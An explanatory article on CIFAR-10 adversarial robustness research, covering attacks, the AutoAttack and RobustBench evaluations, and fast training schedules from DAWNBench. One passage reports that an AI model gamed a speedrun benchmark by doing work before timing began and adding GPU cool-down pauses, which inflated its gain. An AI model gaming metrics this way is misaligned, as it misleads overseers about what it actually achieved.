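# CIFAR-10 and fast training schedules in adversarial robustness research

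## What a robustness score on CIFAR-10 measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately makes small changes to its inputs. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which are neural networks that use a picture's pixel values to score each of a fixed list of classes and then choose the class with the highest score. Anyone who can calculate how those scores respond to each pixel can usually find a change, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network misclassify the picture. Much of the research on preventing this uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 very small photographs. A smaller line of work tries to reduce the computation needed for robust training, and has borrowed short training schedules from DAWNBench, a 2017 competition in fast training that also used CIFAR-10.

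### The images

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton published CIFAR-10 in 2009 and named it after its funder, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. They took the images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that other researchers had built by entering nouns into image search engines and shrinking the results to 32×32 pixels. Search terms are unreliable labels, so the CIFAR team paid students to check the candidate images for each class and reject those that did not belong.

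Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes ten classes of 6,000 colour images each: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Researchers train on 50,000 of the images and test on the other 10,000, so one percentage point on the test set is 100 images. The test set has exactly 1,000 images per class. Each image consists of 3,072 brightness levels from 0 to 255 (32×32 pixels in red, green and blue). Researchers usually rescale these levels to run from 0 to 1, which is why they give attack sizes as fractions of 255.

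A large network can memorise 50,000 images, so nearly everyone varies them during training. In standard augmentation, the training program adds a border of four zero-valued pixels on every side, cuts a random 32×32 window from the result, and mirrors it left to right half the time. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) calls this the classical way of cropping for CIFAR-10. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family of networks, used the same method and tested on the original, uncropped pictures. Augmentation reduced the test error of Krizhevsky's early baseline network from 18% to 11%.

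### Which changes count

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change r that made the network assign that label to x + r while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. They found such a change, hard to see with the naked eye, for every sample they tried on every network they studied.

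In one comparison on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still classified about half the images correctly after random noise had made the digits hard for a person to read. Adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. A network can therefore tolerate large typical disturbances and still fail under a much smaller worst-case one, and adversarial robustness concerns the worst case.

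Measuring robustness requires specifying which changes the attacker may make, known as the threat model. In most CIFAR-10 work, the attacker may produce any image within a fixed radius ε of the original, as long as pixel values stay between 0 and 1. Distance is usually measured with the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ radius lets the attacker alter all 3,072 values at once, each by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an ℓ2 radius limits the changes' combined size and lets the attacker make a few large changes or many small ones.

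| Radius | Usual purpose | What it allows on a CIFAR-10 image |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in ℓ∞ | Attacks; interval-based certificates | Every value moves by up to 8 brightness levels |
| 2/255 in ℓ∞ | Interval-based certificates | Every value moves by up to 2 levels |
| 0.5 in ℓ2 | Attacks | Every value moves by about 2.3 levels, or one value by about 127 |
| 36/255 in ℓ2 | Certificates from Lipschitz bounds | Every value moves by about 0.65 of a level, or one value by 36 |

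Certificates prove that no allowed change can succeed. Interval-based certificates push a range of possible pixel values through the network, and Lipschitz certificates use a limit on how fast its output can change. The fractions in the table are easy to confuse. An attacker who changes every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ allowance of 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than twelve times the ℓ2 radius of 36/255, so readers can infer very little about a score at one radius from a score at the other.

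*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, uses radii of 8/255 and 0.5 for CIFAR-10. These come from earlier work, which chose them so that the correct label should stay the same everywhere inside the radius, though this does not hold for every test image. The paper also assumes a white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the network. It describes robustness to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A real attacker may rotate a picture, recolour it or put a sticker on the object, and the threat models in the table do not cover these changes.

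### The min-max objective, FGSM and PGD

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into a single formula. Write θ for the network's adjustable parameters, x for an image, y for its correct label, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores favour the wrong classes. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small. Robust training looks for

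min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S is the threat model, δ is one allowed change and E is the average over images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: given this network, find the most damaging change. The outer minimum is the trainer's: find the network for which the most damaging change does least damage.

For each batch of training images, adversarial training attacks the current network, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem guarantees that this adjustment is in a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, provided that the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a real network. Mądry and colleagues used the method anyway because the loss on attacked images fell steadily in their experiments.

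What remains is how to solve the inner problem. The cheapest answer is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, how much the loss would rise or fall if each pixel value went up a little. He keeps only the sign of each entry, plus or minus, and moves every value by the full radius in that direction:

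x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such a crude step works because many small changes add up. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of the n input values, with weights of average size m. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n. With ε at 8/255, n at 3,072 and weights of size 0.01, that is about 0.96. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move the sum by less than 0.02. The advantage of coordinating the shifts grows with the number of input values.

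FGSM has an obvious weakness. It uses the gradient at the original image only, and by the time every value has moved eight levels the loss may have bent in another direction. Its inventors built it to be fast, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and made no attempt to find the best possible change. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

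xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest end of that range. For example, with a radius of 8 levels, a pixel value of 100 can vary from 92 to 108. PGD starts at a random point in the range, say 103. With a step size of 2, the value rises to 105, 107 and then 109 while the gradient is positive, and the projection cuts 109 back to 108. If the gradient for this pixel is negative at the new image, the next step lowers the value to 106. Each step updates all 3,072 values in the image at once.

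Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2 at a radius of 8. Its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered test images (clean accuracy), 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD, and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The network was the same in every test, so the ten-point gap between 56.1% and 45.8% comes entirely from the attack. FGSM can overstate robustness by much more. When the researchers trained networks only on FGSM examples at a large radius, the networks learned to handle those examples but had no robustness against PGD.

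### Upper and lower bounds

Ideally, a robustness score would be the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Testing every change is infeasible because, even counting only whole brightness levels, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of an image's 3,072 values. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which means that no efficient general method is known. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on the true share.

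Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. If the attack finds an allowed change that causes a mistake, the image is not robust. If it finds none, the image may be robust, or the attack may have searched badly. Robust accuracy counts the image as a success in either case, so it is an upper bound on the share of images that are robust.

A certificate approaches from below. For each wrong class, a program called a verifier calculates a ceiling on how far that class's score could rise above the correct one's, anywhere within the radius. If every ceiling is below zero, no allowed change can alter the answer. If one is above zero, an adversarial example may exist, or the ceiling may simply be loose. Certified accuracy counts only the proven images and can be too low, never too high. (For randomized smoothing, a technique that classifies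 many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, the guarantee is statistical and holds with high probability.)

Suppose a network classifies 85 of 100 test images correctly. PGD makes it misclassify 33 of those, leaving 52, and a verifier proves 40 of the 52 safe. Robust accuracy is 52% and certified accuracy is 40%. The network's true robustness is between the two, because the other twelve images have neither a successful attack nor a proof. If a stronger attack then breaks five of the twelve and a slower, more exact verifier proves three more safe, the same network has a robust accuracy of 47% and a certified accuracy of 43%.

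The gap also makes networks hard to compare. Suppose a second network scores 49% under the original PGD attack and 45% under the original verifier. The first network has higher robust accuracy (52% to 49%), but the second has higher certified accuracy (45% to 40%). These scores don't show which network is more robust, because the second network's range lies wholly inside the first one's.

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be narrow or very wide. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) measured both scores for networks of one design on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. A network trained with MTL-IBP, a method that blends PGD training with interval bounds, had a certified accuracy of 64.41% and kept 67.69% under attack, so its true robustness is known to within about three points. A network trained with PGD alone kept 72.41% under attack, but its certified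 accuracy was roughly zero, as the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and proved none of the first ten. The verifier could prove nothing about this kind of network in the time allowed, which is not evidence that the network is fragile. It may well be the more robust of the two.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

An upper bound on robustness is loose if the attack behind it is weak, and for years the people who invented a defence also chose the attack used to test it. Their tests often overstated robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that were meant to withstand a fully informed attacker but offered no proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which made attacks like PGD fail even though adversarial examples still existed. The remedy was the adaptive attack, which the tester designs for the particular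 defence. Researchers began to run such attacks on their own defences, but many of these tests were still inadequate. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had all attempted adaptive evaluations.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, concluded that the field needed a test with no parameters to tune. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss, the cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct class a probability that the computer rounds to 1, the gradient of this loss is exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. A defence can cause this by multiplying all its scores by a large constant, which does not change its decisions. On one CIFAR-10 network, by Atzmon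 and colleagues, cross-entropy attacks barely lowered accuracy from the clean figure of 81.30%. Dividing the scores by a constant alone made PGD far more effective, and Croce and Hein's full test put robust accuracy at 40.22%.

That test is AutoAttack, four attacks with all settings fixed in advance:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. The step size starts at twice the radius. At set checkpoints the program halves it if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
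2. Auto-PGD on a loss that divides the lead of the correct class by another difference between scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant then changes nothing. This attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake, and then checks whether it fits within the radius.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries per image.

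Each attack runs only on the images that survived the ones before it, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Croce and Hein ran this set of attacks on 49 published networks without random components, most of them for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for every network but one, by more than ten points in 13 cases and by more than thirty in eight. The CIFAR-10 network released by Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, while a network by Pang and colleagues fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. The Pang network also shows why a single attack is not enough, since Auto-PGD left its accuracy at 89.48% with the cross-entropy loss but reduced it to zero with the other loss.

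Tramèr and colleagues mainly argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which puts them at odds with Croce and Hein's AutoAttack. Croce and Hein concede part of this by offering AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack, goes further to address the objection by restricting entries. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image. All three kinds hinder standard attacks, often without adding much robustness. The organisers run AutoAttack on submitted networks themselves, mark entries that trained on extra data, and publish a second column with the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced.

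They also added a warning for networks whose score drops by more than 0.2 points when Square Attack runs after the gradient attacks. Square Attack has less information than those attacks, so such a drop probably means something is wrong with the gradients. A network by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported a score of 52.4%, prompted this rule. AutoAttack lowered that score to 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack thirty times lowered it to 7.40%. AutoAttack can therefore still be wrong by a factor of two on a network that satisfies all the entry rules. The error seems much smaller for conventional adversarially trained networks. The top CIFAR-10 entry on the 2021 leaderboard scored 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the strongest combination of attacks anyone had tried on it.

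RobustBench is still the most widely used standardized robustness benchmark, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). In recent papers, "robust accuracy on CIFAR-10" usually means an AutoAttack score at 8/255. The leaderboard omits certified accuracy. Croce and colleagues consider lower bounds on robust accuracy much looser than upper bounds for most networks, and the leaderboard's ban on random behaviour would exclude randomized smoothing anyway.

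## Why CIFAR-10 and fast training schedules became the default

The organisers of RobustBench also rank networks on CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size in 100 classes, and on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. But most of the networks on the leaderboard are CIFAR-10 networks. The main reason is the amount of computation adversarial training needs, which grows with both the number of attack steps and the size of the images.

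### What robust training costs

An epoch is one pass through the training set. In each epoch, ordinary training computes one gradient per image to update the network's parameters. PGD training with N steps computes N gradients per image to build the attack and one more to update the network, so N + 1 in all. (*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) rounds this to N.) An epoch of training with the seven-step attack that Mądry and colleagues used therefore takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary epoch.

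Larger images and larger collections add to this. Networks for ImageNet usually take pictures of 224×224 pixels:

- An ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels and a CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 = 1,024, a ratio of 49.
- An ImageNet epoch has 1,280,000 pictures and a CIFAR-10 epoch has 50,000, a ratio of 25.6.
- An ImageNet epoch therefore processes 49 × 25.6 ≈ 1,250 times as many pixels.

By this count, one epoch of seven-step PGD training on ImageNet takes as much computation as 10,000 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. The true ratio is smaller, because ImageNet networks usually shrink the image in their first few layers, while CIFAR-10 networks keep it at full size for longer. But even at a ratio of 1,000, a ten-minute experiment would take about a week.

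The RobustBench leaderboard reflects these constraints. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 186 robust models on it, including 118 (63%) for CIFAR-10 and 38 for CIFAR-100, so 84% were trained on 32×32 images.

| Dataset and radius | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.9 points |
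| CIFAR-10, 0.5 in ℓ2 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 in ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 in ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.5 points |

The last column shows the main finding of *VanillaBench*. Papers on robustness usually compare a new robust network with older robust ones, and seldom give the accuracy the same network would reach with ordinary training. The column makes that comparison for every model whose exact architecture had a published accuracy with ordinary training, which included all 30 ImageNet models but only 50 of the 118 CIFAR-10 models. The published accuracies come from many different training recipes, so part of the loss of accuracy may be due to the recipe rather than adversarial training. The similar losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are also misleading, since the ImageNet radius is half as large.

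### DAWNBench

Slow training was also a problem outside robustness research. By 2017, researchers had published many ways to speed it up, but most measured quantities such as images processed per second rather than the total time needed to train a network. In *DAWNBench*, Coleman, Narayanan and colleagues give the example of two tricks that speed up training on MNIST by factors of 3.1 and 3. Nobody knew whether combining them would speed up training by a factor of 9.3, or how it would affect accuracy.

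Choosing a batch size by throughput or accuracy alone can also lead to a poor choice. When the DAWNBench team trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, batches of 2,048 images gave the highest throughput and batches of 32 gave the highest accuracy. Batches of 256 were the sensible choice because they came within 0.43 points of the highest accuracy in a little over half the time that batches of 32 took.

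The team therefore ran a competition in which entrants had to train a network to a fixed clean accuracy. The target was 94% on CIFAR-10 and 93% "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the network's five highest-scoring ones. Four separate rankings covered the time and dollar cost of training, and the speed and cost of running the finished network. Entrants could choose any network, hardware, software and training algorithm. Stanford DAWN's *Introducing DAWNBench* (2017) announced the competition in November 2017, with a first deadline of 20 April 2018.

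Fast.ai, a small non-profit laboratory whose team included part-time students, won both CIFAR-10 training rankings. Howard (2018) describes the work in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25; and CIFAR10 for USD 0.26*. The team entered ten days before the deadline, when the leading entry took a little over an hour. Using a schedule from a paper that Howard thought the field had overlooked, they trained a 50-layer ResNet to 94% accuracy in about 15 minutes and an 18-layer one in ten. Ben Johnson, a fast.ai student working independently, changed how the network pools its features near the output and cut the time to six minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The team's own fastest entry took less than three minutes with a wider 34-layer network on eight GPUs, and their cheapest run cost 26 cents.

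The same schedule did not work on ImageNet, where Howard's team could not reach the 93% target with very high learning rates. The team turned to progressive resizing, training first on small images (128×128) and later on larger ones (up to 288×288). This cut the run to three hours and $25.

The DAWNBench organisers analysed the top CIFAR-10 entry to find out which techniques mattered. According to Stanford DAWN's *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning* (2018), the entry's speed depended on low-precision arithmetic and the hardware to run it, a learning rate that rises and falls, and large batches with a warm-up period. Robustness researchers adopted the learning rate schedule and the low-precision arithmetic.

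### The triangular schedule

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each update. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and very slow if it is too low. A schedule changes the rate during training.

The triangular schedule, in the form that Wong and colleagues use, raises the rate in a straight line from zero to a peak and lowers it in a straight line back to zero. Write λ for the peak, T for the planned length of the run in epochs and t for the number of epochs completed. The learning rate η is then

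η(t) = 2λt / T for the first half of the run (t ≤ T/2)

η(t) = 2λ(1 − t/T) for the second half (t ≥ T/2)

The older habit is the step schedule, which holds the rate constant and cuts it, usually by a factor of ten, at two or three points. After k cuts the rate is λ/10ᵏ. A cosine schedule starts at the peak and falls along half a cosine wave:

η(t) = (λ/2)(1 + cos(πt/T))

For a run of 15 epochs, with the step schedule cutting after epochs 8 and 11, the three give these rates as a share of the peak:

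| Epochs completed | Triangular | Step | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 7.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |

All three schedules have an average learning rate of about half their peak. Unlike the other two, the triangular schedule raises the rate gradually at first, which lets the network settle before the large steps begin and so allows a higher peak. It also keeps the rate fairly high until late in the run. At epoch 12, its rate is four times that of the cosine schedule and forty times that of the step schedule.

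The formula for the triangular schedule includes the length of the run, T, so the user has to choose T in advance. After six epochs, the learning rate is 0.8λ in a 15-epoch run but 0.4λ in a 30-epoch run. A researcher who wants to know whether a method would improve with more training therefore has to start again from the beginning instead of extending the short run.

The original policy repeated the rise and fall many times between a minimum and a maximum rate, as Smith and Topin describe in *Exploring loss function topology with cyclical learning rates* (2017), which is why many papers call even a single triangle a "cyclic" schedule. Other variants reach the peak earlier. For example, the schedule in Jordan's *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) starts at a fifth of the maximum rate, reaches the maximum 20% of the way through, and then declines to zero.

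### The argument for large learning rates

The paper Howard thought had been overlooked is Smith and Topin's *Super-Convergence* (2017). They trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate once to a peak of 3, about ten times the usual values, and then lowering it. The network reached 92.4% accuracy in 10,000 updates. With a step schedule, it peaked at 91.2% after about 80,000.

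Smith and Topin chose the maximum learning rate with a range test, a trial run in which the rate climbs steadily from near zero. In most networks, accuracy rises to a peak and then falls, and the rate at the peak becomes the maximum for the real run. With this ResNet, accuracy stayed high up to a rate of 3.0, which they took as a sign that very fast training was possible.

Smith and Topin's explanation is that large learning rates regularise, meaning that they keep a network from fitting its training images too closely. A network taking large steps cannot settle in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small change in the parameters would raise the loss sharply, so it ends up in a wide, flat one. Many researchers associate flat valleys with better accuracy on new images. Smith and Topin estimated the curvature of the loss along the training path and found it small, as their explanation predicts.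 They also concluded that large learning rates require weakening other forms of regularisation. For one family of networks, they cut weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶.

The evidence for faster training is good, but the evidence for a better final network is weaker because the comparison run performed poorly. Coleman and colleagues trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with small batches and reached 93.8% accuracy, well above both of Smith and Topin's figures. "Very fast" is also relative, since most of Smith and Topin's runs used batches of 1,000 images, and at that size 10,000 updates amount to 200 epochs. Work on fast adversarial training now commonly uses much shorter runs of 15 or 30 epochs.

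Smith and Topin's method also helped most when training data were scarce. The large learning rate beat the step schedule by 1.2 points with the full training set and by 9.2 points (80.6% against 71.4%) with 10,000 images. The gain was larger for a 20-layer network (1.8 points) than for a 110-layer one (1.1 points). Both trends suggest that the benefit shrinks as datasets grow and networks get deeper, which fits fast.ai's trouble with ImageNet.

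### Mixed precision

Computers usually store each of a network's numbers in 32 bits. Using 16 bits halves the memory, and recent GPUs have circuits that multiply 16-bit numbers much faster. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) showed how to do most of the training computation in 16 bits without losing accuracy.

Small updates can vanish when the program adds them to large weights. In the 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.001, so adding 0.0004 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1, even if the addition is repeated thousands of times. Narang and colleagues keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, apply the updates to that copy, and make a new 16-bit version for each round of computation. When they trained a speech-recognition network without the master copy, its accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms.

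The 16-bit format also rounds gradients much below 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) to zero. Loss scaling addresses this by multiplying the loss, and therefore every gradient, by a constant that brings small gradients into the representable range. The program then divides the gradients by the same constant before updating the weights. One object-detection network failed to train without loss scaling but matched its 32-bit accuracy with a constant of 8. Loss scaling matters less for image classifiers. Six ImageNet networks trained without it came within about 0.4 points of their 32-bit accuracy, and Wong and colleagues did not need it on CIFAR-10 either. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that a newer 16-bit format, bfloat16, makes loss scaling unnecessary because it covers the same range of magnitudes as the 32-bit format.

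Mixed precision is the less worrying of the two borrowed techniques because it speeds up training and otherwise leaves it nearly unchanged. The triangular schedule changes the course of training and can therefore produce a different network.

### What the schedules were selected for

DAWNBench entrants kept the techniques that got a network to 94% clean accuracy soonest and discarded the rest. None of the rankings tested networks against adversarial attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that *VanillaBench* lists has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is too low to qualify for DAWNBench.

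A schedule that wins a speed competition may also suit adversarial training, but the win isn't evidence that it does. In adversarial training the network has to fit attacked images that change whenever the network changes, so the best learning rate and training length may be different. Wong and colleagues borrowed from DAWNBench because adversarial training was slow enough to hold back research, the top entries trained ordinary networks in minutes, and the schedule and half-precision arithmetic took only a few extra lines of code. They tuned the peak learning rate separately for each training method, raising it as far as they could before the training loss diverged. With one-step attacks, they trained a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, a result that made other researchers likely to copy their approach.

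Stanford DAWN found that tuning a run to reach a lower clean accuracy quickly can prevent it from ever reaching a higher one. The rising and falling learning rates in some CIFAR-10 entries also seemed to make results less stable from run to run. The organisers checked whether fast training had produced networks that did well only on the benchmark's own images. In *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark*, Coleman, Kang and colleagues (2018) tested the fast ImageNet networks on 2,864 new photographs from Flickr and found that they did about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50. This is reassuring about clean accuracy on ImageNet, but the test didn't measure robustness. The analysis left out CIFAR-10 because it "does not reflect the scale of production workloads".

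Training times kept falling after the competition ended. The last DAWNBench winner took ten seconds on eight GPUs, which Jordan equates to about 32 seconds on a single A100, a newer GPU. His own 2024 program takes 3.29 seconds on an A100, and a later version takes 2.59. The company Hiverge reduced this to 1.98 seconds. The AI model Claude Fable 5 set the fastest time so far, 1.828 seconds, in a test by the group Fulcrum, described in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. Fable started from Hiverge's program and added progressive resizing, the technique fast.ai used on ImageNet in 2018.

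Part of Fable's apparent progress was not real. Its best program prepared the altered training images before timing began, and paused for a minute before each run to let the GPU cool down. Fulcrum first measured a 22% improvement, but 7.6% remained after they removed such tricks and ran the program 200 times.

These records depend on tiny networks and a modest accuracy target. Jordan's network has fewer than two million parameters and reaches 94% only by averaging its predictions over six slightly shifted or mirrored copies of each test image. Without the averaging, it scores 93.2%. His version for 96% accuracy takes 46 seconds and twenty times as much computation.

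### The case for CIFAR-10

Researchers who work on CIFAR-10 know that it is small, and have good reasons for using it anyway.

Small experiments are easy to repeat. Two runs of the same program end with slightly different networks, and Jordan puts the standard deviation of their clean accuracy at 0.14 points. Suppose a change to the recipe raises average accuracy by 0.02 points. To confirm this at the usual 5% level of significance takes about

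(1.645 × 0.14 / 0.02)² ≈ 133 runs

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that a one-sided test requires. With an ordinary five-minute training run this takes 11 hours of GPU time, and with Jordan's program it takes seven minutes. Some questions need far more runs. Jordan cites a study that trained three million networks to find out how individual training images affect a network's answers, which would be unthinkable on ImageNet. Robustness researchers rarely look for effects as small as 0.02 points, but adversarial training multiplies the cost of every run, so they benefit from a small dataset all the more.

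A shared benchmark also makes results comparable. The 98 networks on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard were tested on the same images, with the same perturbation radius and attacks. An author who uses a different dataset has to retrain all the competing methods on it to make a comparison, which few can afford to do on ImageNet.

Howard's argument is about access. CIFAR-10 is 160 megabytes, compared with 160 gigabytes for ImageNet, and he thinks it is close to the amount of data most organisations have. He worries that easy access to computing power makes researchers at large companies less inventive, and that people without it give up before they start. He thinks a good experimenter with a slow computer should always be able to beat a poor one with a fast computer. His own team's win is a fair example, although it was in a race on a small dataset.

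Finally, the problem is still unsolved even on a dataset as small as CIFAR-10. Ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% accuracy on it, while the most robust network that *VanillaBench* lists keeps 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. On this view, researchers who hope to protect larger systems should first be able to protect a ten-class classifier. This is a persuasive reason to keep working on CIFAR-10, but it gives less reason to trust the ranking of methods there, because a method could do badly merely for lack of data and do well with more.

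### From a CIFAR-10 result to a claim about scale

A typical paper reports that method A beats method B on CIFAR-10, for example with 54% robust accuracy to B's 52%. Readers tend to conclude that A is better in general, including for larger images and networks. That conclusion depends on five assumptions.

1. The score tracks true robustness. Robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so A's networks may simply be harder to attack with the standard methods. A lead in certified accuracy may likewise mean only that A's networks are easier to verify.

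2. The method caused the gain, and the recipe did not. If A used a triangular schedule and the figure for B comes from an older paper with a step schedule, the two points may belong to the schedule. In Smith and Topin's experiments, a wide ResNet reached 88.7% clean accuracy after 200 epochs with a step schedule and 91.3% after 50 epochs with a single rise and fall. Extra data can have the same effect, and about a quarter of the networks on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard used some. Giving A and B the same recipe helps, but is not always fair either, because a recipe tuned for A may be a bad one for B.

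3. The gain holds on new images. Researchers have been choosing designs by their scores on the same 10,000 test pictures for many years, and some of those choices will have suited these particular pictures and no others.

4. The order survives larger data and models. Suppose A works by making up for a shortage of training images. Its lead would then shrink as the dataset grew, as the advantage of large learning rates did in Smith and Topin's experiments, and B could overtake it.

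5. The threat model matters in use. If real attackers use means that the radius does not cover, a two-point lead at 8/255 may be worth nothing.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is about 59%. If any of them is false, A may still be the better method at scale, but the CIFAR-10 result is no longer a good reason to think so.

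Fast training makes some of these premises easier to test. A group with one GPU can attack both networks harder, retrain A and B under several recipes, and try them on newly collected 32×32 images. Testing whether the ranking of A and B holds on ImageNet requires the long training runs that CIFAR-10 let researchers avoid. Whether an attacker would stay within the perturbation radius depends on how people use and abuse the finished system, so researchers can't find out by training networks at any scale.

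## How fast schedules cut the cost of adversarial training

Wong and colleagues replaced the seven-step PGD attack in adversarial training with a single gradient step and adopted the triangular schedule and 16-bit arithmetic from DAWNBench. Their training run was about 400 times faster than the original PGD training of Mądry and colleagues. The schedule and the single step each account for only part of that speed-up. The single step also introduced a new way for training to fail.

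### "Free" adversarial training

The title *Fast is better than free* refers to a rival method from the year before. PGD training runs the network forward and backward separately for each attack step and for the update. But a single backward pass can deliver the gradients for both the pixels and the network's parameters. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used this to get the attack at almost no extra cost. Their method keeps a running change δ to the images:

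1. Add δ to a batch of images and run the network forward and backward once.
2. Update the network with the parameter gradient.
3. Move every value of δ up or down by the full radius, according to the sign of the pixel gradient, and cut off anything beyond the radius.
4. Repeat with the same batch, m times in all, then carry δ over to the next batch.

The repeats give each image several attack steps, since a single step would be a weak attack. Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs by the number of repeats, m, so that the total computation equals that of ordinary training. With m = 8, a run that uses as much computation as 205 ordinary epochs passes through the data about 26 times.

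On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, free training with eight repeats of each minibatch (m = 8) took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training of the same kind of network. Under twenty-step PGD, the free-trained network reached 46.82% accuracy and the PGD-trained network 45.84%. With m = 2, free training reached only 33.92%. On CIFAR-100, free training reached 25.88% robust accuracy, compared with 22.76% for seven-step PGD training.

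The saving mattered most on ImageNet, where earlier teams had used 53 and 128 GPUs for adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues used free training to train a ResNet-50 on four GPUs in about two days. At a radius of 4/255, free training kept 31.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 36.4% for two-step PGD training, which took 3.46 times as long.

### One step from a random start

Free training still took 785 minutes, or about 13 hours, while DAWNBench entrants were training ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in minutes. Wong and colleagues looked for a faster method in FGSM, the one-step attack that most researchers had dismissed for training. Like FGSM, free training takes steps of the full radius, yet it produces robust networks. One difference is that FGSM starts at the original image, while free training starts from the perturbation left over from the previous batch. Because that perturbation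 was computed for other images, it is not a particularly good starting point for new ones, so Wong and colleagues guessed that any nonzero start would work.

Their version of FGSM therefore begins at a random point within the radius:

δ₀ = a random value between −ε and ε for each pixel value

δ = clip( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ₀, y)), −ε, ε )

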